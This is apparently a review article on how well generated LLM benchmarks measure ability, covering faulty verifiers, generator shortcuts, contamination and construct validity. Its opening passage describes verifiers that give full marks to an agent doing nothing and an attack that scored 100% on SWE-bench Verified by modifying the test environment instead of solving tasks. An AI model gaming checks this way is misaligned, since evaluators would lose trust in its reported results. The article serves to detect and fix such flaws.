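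On 89 tasks, the official verifier judged every version correctly. On 33, it accepted at least one broken solution, and on average it caught 53% of the broken solutions. On the other 24, the correct solution leaves the database unchanged, so comparing the database before and after can't distinguish a correct agent from one that does nothing. An agent that did nothing would get full marks on 23 of these tasks, or 16% of the full set. The verifier didn't reject the harmless variations on any task.

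Yin and colleagues also found defects in official verifiers, and dropped 45 of their original 267 tasks because of them. These included all 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. For 35 of those, the software that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. The two papers share three authors, so they are not fully independent evidence, but both found these defects by running the verifiers on actual answers.

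An agent may also be able to tamper with the verifier. Zhang and colleagues cite an attack that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified and two other benchmarks without solving any tasks. The official tests ran in an environment the agent could modify, and the scoring software accepted their results without checking them.

### How makers can find these faults

A benchmark maker who labels items with a solver can write a second solver independently and compare the answers, which catches programming errors in either one. If each solver were wrong on 2% of items and their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on 0.04%. In practice their mistakes are often related, especially if the same person or model wrote both. If both solvers start from the same formal version of a question, the comparison also won't reveal that the English wording means something different.

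Blind re-solving can catch bad wording. A person or model who hasn't seen the key answers each question as the test-taker will see it, and the maker investigates any disagreement. Suppose the re-solver gets 90% of the sound items right in the earlier example of 1,000 items. The re-solver would disagree with the key on about 145 items, 50 because the key is wrong and 95 because the re-solver is wrong. These are the same 145 items a difficulty filter would have kept as "hard". Investigating them is much less work than rechecking all 1,000. But the method is weakest on the hardest questions, where the re-solver is often wrong, and it misses any mistake the re-solver shares with the key.

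Another sign that a key may be wrong is that strong models fail the question while weak models get it right. Zheng and colleagues checked each question for this pattern and found it in 7% to 12% of the questions by each of their six main question-writers. Some of these questions may be sound, since the pattern can occur by chance when only ten or so models have answered.

To check that an item is solvable, the maker can plant a solution or search every possibility, as a program could have done for the river-crossing puzzle with six pairs. This can show that an answer exists, but not that the verifier will accept it, so the maker also has to run the verifier on a known solution in the environment where models will be tested. When Zhang and colleagues ran this check on a newer version of Terminal-Bench, the reference solutions failed the tests on 22 of 66 tasks. They attribute the failures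 to their setup rather than the tests, but a model tested in that setup would still have lost the marks.

A thorough check of a verifier needs at least four kinds of answer:

- the reference solution, to confirm that the item can be passed
- an empty answer, to catch verifiers that reward doing nothing
- correct answers that differ from the reference, to catch verifiers that are too strict
- nearly correct answers, to catch verifiers that are too lenient

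The maker can then test these answers by deleting one check from the verifier. If every answer still gets the same verdict, none depended on that check, and the maker needs to add an answer that does. Both Yin's and Zhang's teams use this method, which software engineers call mutation testing. They also run each verifier repeatedly to catch verdicts that change from one run to the next.

A check of a verifier can miss a serious fault if it leaves out one kind of answer. Zhang and colleagues checked 140 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and 138 passed. They used the original fix, an empty one and, for most tasks, the original with a line missing. They didn't try alternative correct fixes, so they couldn't detect official tests that reject valid fixes, one of the faults for which OpenAI had criticised the same benchmark.

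## What does a score say about ability in general?

If every answer key in a benchmark is right and its verifier never makes a mistake, a model marked correct on 90 of 100 3-SAT puzzles has solved those 90. But most people want to conclude something broader, such as that the model is good at logical reasoning. Psychologists face the same problem when they test intelligence or personality, traits that nobody can measure directly. They use the term **construct validity** for how well a score supports a claim about what the test is supposed to measure.

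The 90 puzzles could support four increasingly broad claims, and each needs more evidence than the one before:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model can solve about 90% of the items this generator produces | A random sample and a margin of error |
| It does about as well on 3-SAT formulas in general | Tests on formulas that other people made or collected in other ways |
| It is good at logical reasoning | Good results on different tasks that need logic, and a check that no shortcut explains the score |
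| It will be useful for work that needs logic, such as checking contracts | Results from that work |

Statistics alone can support the claim about a model's success rate on the generator's items. A score of 90 out of 100 is consistent with a true success rate between about 83% and 94%. With the same 90% score on 10,000 items, the range would shrink to between 89.4% and 90.6%, and a generator can easily produce that many. But extra items from the same generator don't add support for any of the broader claims.

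### How many benchmark makers check?

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how benchmark makers justify their claims. They began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189 papers, and a language model cut these to 522. Twenty-nine experts then read those and kept 445 that introduced benchmarks for language models.

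Only 53.4% of the 445 papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Some papers compared the benchmark with others for similar abilities (35.2%) or with a more realistic setting (31.2%). Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

These percentages are approximate. Two experts independently reviewed 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that AI companies released without publishing them at a conference.

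Among other things, Bean and colleagues advise defining the ability precisely, checking whether unrelated skills affect the score, and studying the mistakes models make. Their example is GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. They consider it a generally valid test of solving such problems, but less clearly a test of "logical reasoning", partly because its makers say that some of the difficulty comes from reading comprehension.

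Human exams have similar flaws. AIME, an American mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use convenient numbers. A model's AIME score may therefore not predict how it handles awkward numbers, which a generator can easily produce. Bean and colleagues also recommend procedural generation to keep benchmarks up to date.

### New items from the same generator

*DecisionPivot* (Zhuang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) provides unusually good evidence that a ranking need not depend on which items the generators happen to produce. The benchmark tests models that choose between fixed options, for example whether a user may open a folder. Its core has 7,800 items from 13 generators. After the first tests, the team ran seven of the generators again with new random seeds to produce 4,200 new items. The rankings of 34 models on the old and new items had a correlation of 0.994, where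 1 would mean exactly the same order. For 32 of the models, the change in score was within the margin of error.

Zhuang and colleagues write that the agreement between rankings on old and new items applies to fresh samples from the same designs, not to cases that somebody else designed independently. If one of their generators had a flaw, the old and new items would share it, and the rankings would agree just as well.

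Fresh items can also help to detect memorised answers. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VeRA*, had GPT-5 turn problems from existing mathematics benchmarks into small generators, each with a question template, a program that picks new values and a program that computes the answer. They then tested 16 models on the original problems and on new versions:

| Benchmark | Original problems (%) | New versions (%) |
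|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: easy and widely circulated | 94.85 | 95.20 |
| Beyond-AIME: hard and less widely used | 58.34 | 57.30 |
| AIME 2025: hard and widely circulated | 79.21 | 72.13 |
| AIME 2024: the same, for a year longer | 84.46 | 70.25 |

All 16 models did worse on the new versions of both AIME sets. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models were familiar with the original problems. That is plausible, since Beyond-AIME went through the same process and the models' average score on it hardly changed.

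However, each AIME set has only 30 problems, so a drop of 14 points is about four problems. Changing the numbers can also make a problem harder. One original problem is about colouring the corners of an octagon. The new version uses a 12-sided polygon, which requires analysing more cases, and Gemini 3 Pro solved the original but made a mistake in one of the extra cases. A few changes like this could lower every model's score even if no model had memorised anything. As a more decisive test, Cheng and colleagues suggest repeating the comparison with a problem set published after all the models were trained.

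### Learning the generator instead of the subject

New random seeds prevent a model from reciting stored answers, but it can still learn regularities in the generator because the same program produces every item.

CLADDER, a generator from 2023, produces yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. A typical question describes which things influence which, gives probabilities and asks whether changing one thing would make another more likely. A formal theory of causation determines the answers. Researchers have used CLADDER data in more than 20 other evaluations, and many have taken high scores as evidence that language models can reason about causes.

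Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, generated 9,866 new CLADDER questions and studied the generator's code. They found several ways to get the right answer without working through the causal problem:

- For many questions about average effects, it is enough to compare the first two probabilities and notice whether the question says "increase" or "decrease".
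- For one type of question, the answer is always "no" if the question asks whether one thing affects another, and always "yes" if it asks whether it *doesn't*. The numbers make no difference.
- When two separate causes share an effect, neither cause influences the other, so some questions have the same answer whatever the numbers are.
- In one published set, recognising the story is often enough, because the generator gives its causes consistent directions.

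The shared-effect case is less clearly a fault than the others. Someone who works out the answer from the causal structure is reasoning about causes, but a model could also learn the answer as a fixed response.

Clarke and colleagues then trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, on features such as the length of the question, a few of its numbers and the presence of certain words. It got 87% of new questions right. GPT-5.6 Sol got 84% without extended reasoning and 94% with it. The team also trained four open language models on public CLADDER questions. On newly generated questions, the four models scored 52% to 64% before this training and above 94% after 16,000 training examples. None of them had seen the test questions, but the same generator had produced their training examples.

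The researchers also deleted information that a causal reasoner would need. Removing the background conditions, the description of what causes what, or both lowered five leading models' scores by at most 4.2 percentage points. When the questions lacked numbers needed to calculate the answer, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Clarke and colleagues think the models had most likely learned superficial patterns from CLADDER data in their training.

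The experiments show that a high CLADDER score is not good evidence of causal reasoning, but they are less convincing about what the leading models do instead. A model without the causal description can assume a typical one, and common sense about the story may suggest an answer when the numbers are missing.

The results on CounterBench, a separately designed set of similar questions, are also hard to reconcile with this explanation. The four models that the team trained on CLADDER scored between 59% and 72% on it, while the leading models scored about 50%, no better than chance. If the leading models had picked up the same patterns, they should have done better. However, GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost the same, which may point to a problem with CounterBench or the prompt. CounterBench also has shortcuts of its own, since the random forest scored 79% using only surface features.

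Clarke and colleagues suggest keeping a generator and all its output secret, or always comparing language models with a simpler model trained on the public data. Zhuang and colleagues ran similar checks on their own benchmark. Rules that ignored an item's content did little better than chance. But on one family of items, about whether a proposed software call is correct for a user's request, a program that checked the call only against the tool's specification got 91.7% right.

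### When the puzzles become training material

Li and colleagues, who made the NP-Engine optimisation puzzles, used reinforcement learning to train the small model Qwen2.5-7B on ten types of puzzle, rewarding well-formatted, valid and high-quality answers. The table compares the trained model with models from the same family that did not have this training. The other benchmarks cover logic, mathematics, science and instruction following.

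| Model | Valid answers on the puzzles (%) | Average on five other benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 13.8 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.6 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36.2 | 59.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 41.2 | 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 43.4 | 63.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training | 93.1 | 53.6 |

After training, the small model gave valid answers more often than OpenAI's o3, but it gained only 3.2 points on the other benchmarks. Its largest gain was 6.1 points on following instructions, which may be partly due to the reward for correct formatting. It gained 4.1 points on GPQA Diamond, a science test with 198 questions, so it answered about eight more questions correctly. Its scores on the two mathematics benchmarks each rose by about two points.

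Li and colleagues argue that training on more types of puzzle improves transfer, but their evidence is thin. The average on the other benchmarks was 53.0 with three types, 52.9 with five, 53.1 with seven and 53.6 with all ten. Training on the travelling salesman problem alone could raise it to 52.9, so most of the gain probably didn't depend on the variety of puzzles. Training on the 418 puzzle types from He and colleagues raised the BIG-Bench Hard score of a model of the same size by nine points, perhaps because that benchmark is more like the training puzzles.

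Even on the puzzles themselves, the model learned less than its success rate suggests. After training on the travelling salesman problem alone, it gave a valid tour every time, up from 4% of the time before, but its tours averaged only 29% of the quality of a heuristic program's. Visiting 50 cities in random order would score about 22% if the cities were scattered evenly over a square. The model had mostly learned to list every city once, which involves little optimisation.

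Once a developer has trained a model on a generator's output, the model's score is no longer comparable with the scores of models that have never seen that output. Ranking models by valid answers would put the trained 7-billion-parameter model above o3. Cheng and colleagues recommend that developers document such training and hold back some material for testing. Holding back entire generators gives better evidence of general ability than holding back new items from familiar ones, because it tests whether a model can handle a new computation rather than repeat one it has practised. The network trained on query containment, for example, did well only on items from its own generator.

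### Changing one fact at a time

Generated benchmarks have an advantage over most exams because their makers can change only one fact and know exactly how the answer should change. Zhuang and colleagues build most of their generated items this way. In one pair, a buyer wants the price plus shipping to be less than 500.84 Swedish kronor. The price is 476.80 in both items. Shipping costs 24.03 in the first, so the total is one öre under the limit, and 24.05 in the second, so it is one öre over. Perplexity Decider, a leading model, gave the first a 0.86 probability of meeting the buyer's conditions and the second 0.84. It therefore answered "yes" both times and got only the first right.

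Marking the items separately would give the model half marks. Zhuang and colleagues also report the share of groups in which a model gets every item right, and on that measure this pair scores zero. On another family of items, about changes to the wording of an agreement, a reader who ignored the facts of each case could get 66.7% of the items right but only one of the 201 groups. Many shortcuts score much lower when whole groups are marked.

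Scoring by group also reveals differences between models that ordinary scores can hide. On a collection of 35 public test sets, Perplexity Decider scored 57.0 and JEV-27B scored 54.4, but they got 70.1% and 44.2% of the generated groups entirely right. The public tests cover different tasks and use different scoring, so the grouping explains only part of the contrast. Zhuang and colleagues, who developed the two models that scored highest on their benchmark, call for independent evaluation.

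Controlling the generator doesn't guarantee that a comparison isolates one variable. The benchmark's difficulty settings make cases longer and more complicated at the same time, so when a model does worse at a higher setting, nobody can tell whether it struggled with the length or the reasoning.

### Comparing generated and human-made questions

Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had GPT-4 Turbo recreate parts of two reading tests that people had written. CondaQA tests understanding of negation, and DROP tests reasoning about quantities. GPT-4 Turbo wrote new questions, then edited the questions or passages to test particular skills. Sixteen language researchers compared its work with the human originals and usually judged that it followed the original instructions at least as well.

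The generated versions were also easier for the models. On DROP, all five models tested scored 17 to 24 points higher on the generated version. On CondaQA, the increases ranged from almost nothing to 14 points, and GPT-4o moved from last place to first. Llama 3.3 was a partial exception because it was less consistent across related passages in the generated version. Gill and colleagues suggest that the original questions were harder because the human writers were more creative. The prompts used to generate the new versions may also have made the questions simpler by dividing the writing into simple steps.

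The samples were small, so chance may explain some of the changes in ranking. The team also dropped generated items if fewer than two out of three people agreed on the answer, and removing ambiguous items may have made the generated version easier. A language model wrote these questions and people supplied the answers, so the findings don't apply directly to puzzles that a program generates and solves. But they show that a question can follow all the instructions and still lose much of what made the original difficult.

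Cheng and colleagues tried to make problems harder and had a program compute each new answer. On 14 AIME problems, the models' average fell from 84.9% to 68.7%. But on a set of olympiad problems chosen because models had failed them, it rose from 31.8% to 44.6%. Replacements for problems chosen this way would tend to be easier. The researchers also think that requiring a computable answer turns problems that need an insight into problems a solver can finish by trying cases. If so, the new problems differ in difficulty and also test a somewhat different ability.

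### Why matching rankings are weak evidence

Defenders of generated benchmarks often point out that these benchmarks rank models in much the same order as human-made ones. In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) had language models write questions about passages from 12 existing datasets, then compared the results with those from lightly edited human questions about the same passages. The correlation between the two sets of results was 0.91 for model rankings and 0.74 for accuracy scores. This is encouraging for anyone who needs a cheap way to choose a model for a specialised subject. Zhuang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 between their generated and public tests, though for only eight models.

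Two tests can rank models the same way without measuring the same thing. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better. Similarly, larger and newer language models tend to be better at almost everything. If two tests each correlate at 0.9 with a model's overall strength and have nothing else in common, they will correlate at 0.81 with each other. CLADDER scores have risen steadily with models' release dates, so they would probably agree with many other benchmarks despite the shortcuts.

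The five untrained Qwen models in Li and colleagues' results rank in the same order on the puzzles and on the other benchmarks. This agreement seems to suggest that the puzzles measure general ability, but it depended on nobody training for the puzzles. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model scored far above the largest model on the puzzles but still almost ten points below it on the other benchmarks.

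Psychologists check whether a test's scores correlate with scores on other tests of the same ability (*convergent validity*) and correlate less with scores on tests of different abilities (*discriminant validity*). Scores on a causal reasoning test, for example, should correlate more with scores on other causal tests than with scores on a vocabulary test. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts these checks to 56 AI benchmarks. These checks work best on models of similar overall strength, because scores on almost any two tests will correlate when the models vary widely in strength.

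### From a test to a job

A model can have the ability a benchmark is meant to measure and still be of little use in practice, because generated benchmarks rarely mix kinds of cases in the proportions found in practice. In most of Zhuang and colleagues' yes-or-no families, half the items contain a planted problem, such as a double booking or a forbidden request. Perplexity Decider was right on 80.9% of the items with a planted problem and the same share of those without one.

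Suppose a company used this model to screen 1,000 requests, ten of which had a problem, and the model was as accurate as on the benchmark. It would catch about eight of the ten, but it would also raise about 189 false alarms, so only about 4% of its warnings would be correct. Another model with the same benchmark score might make most of its errors by missing problems and raise far fewer false alarms. To choose between them, the company would need to know how often problems occur in its own requests and how harmful each kind of mistake is.
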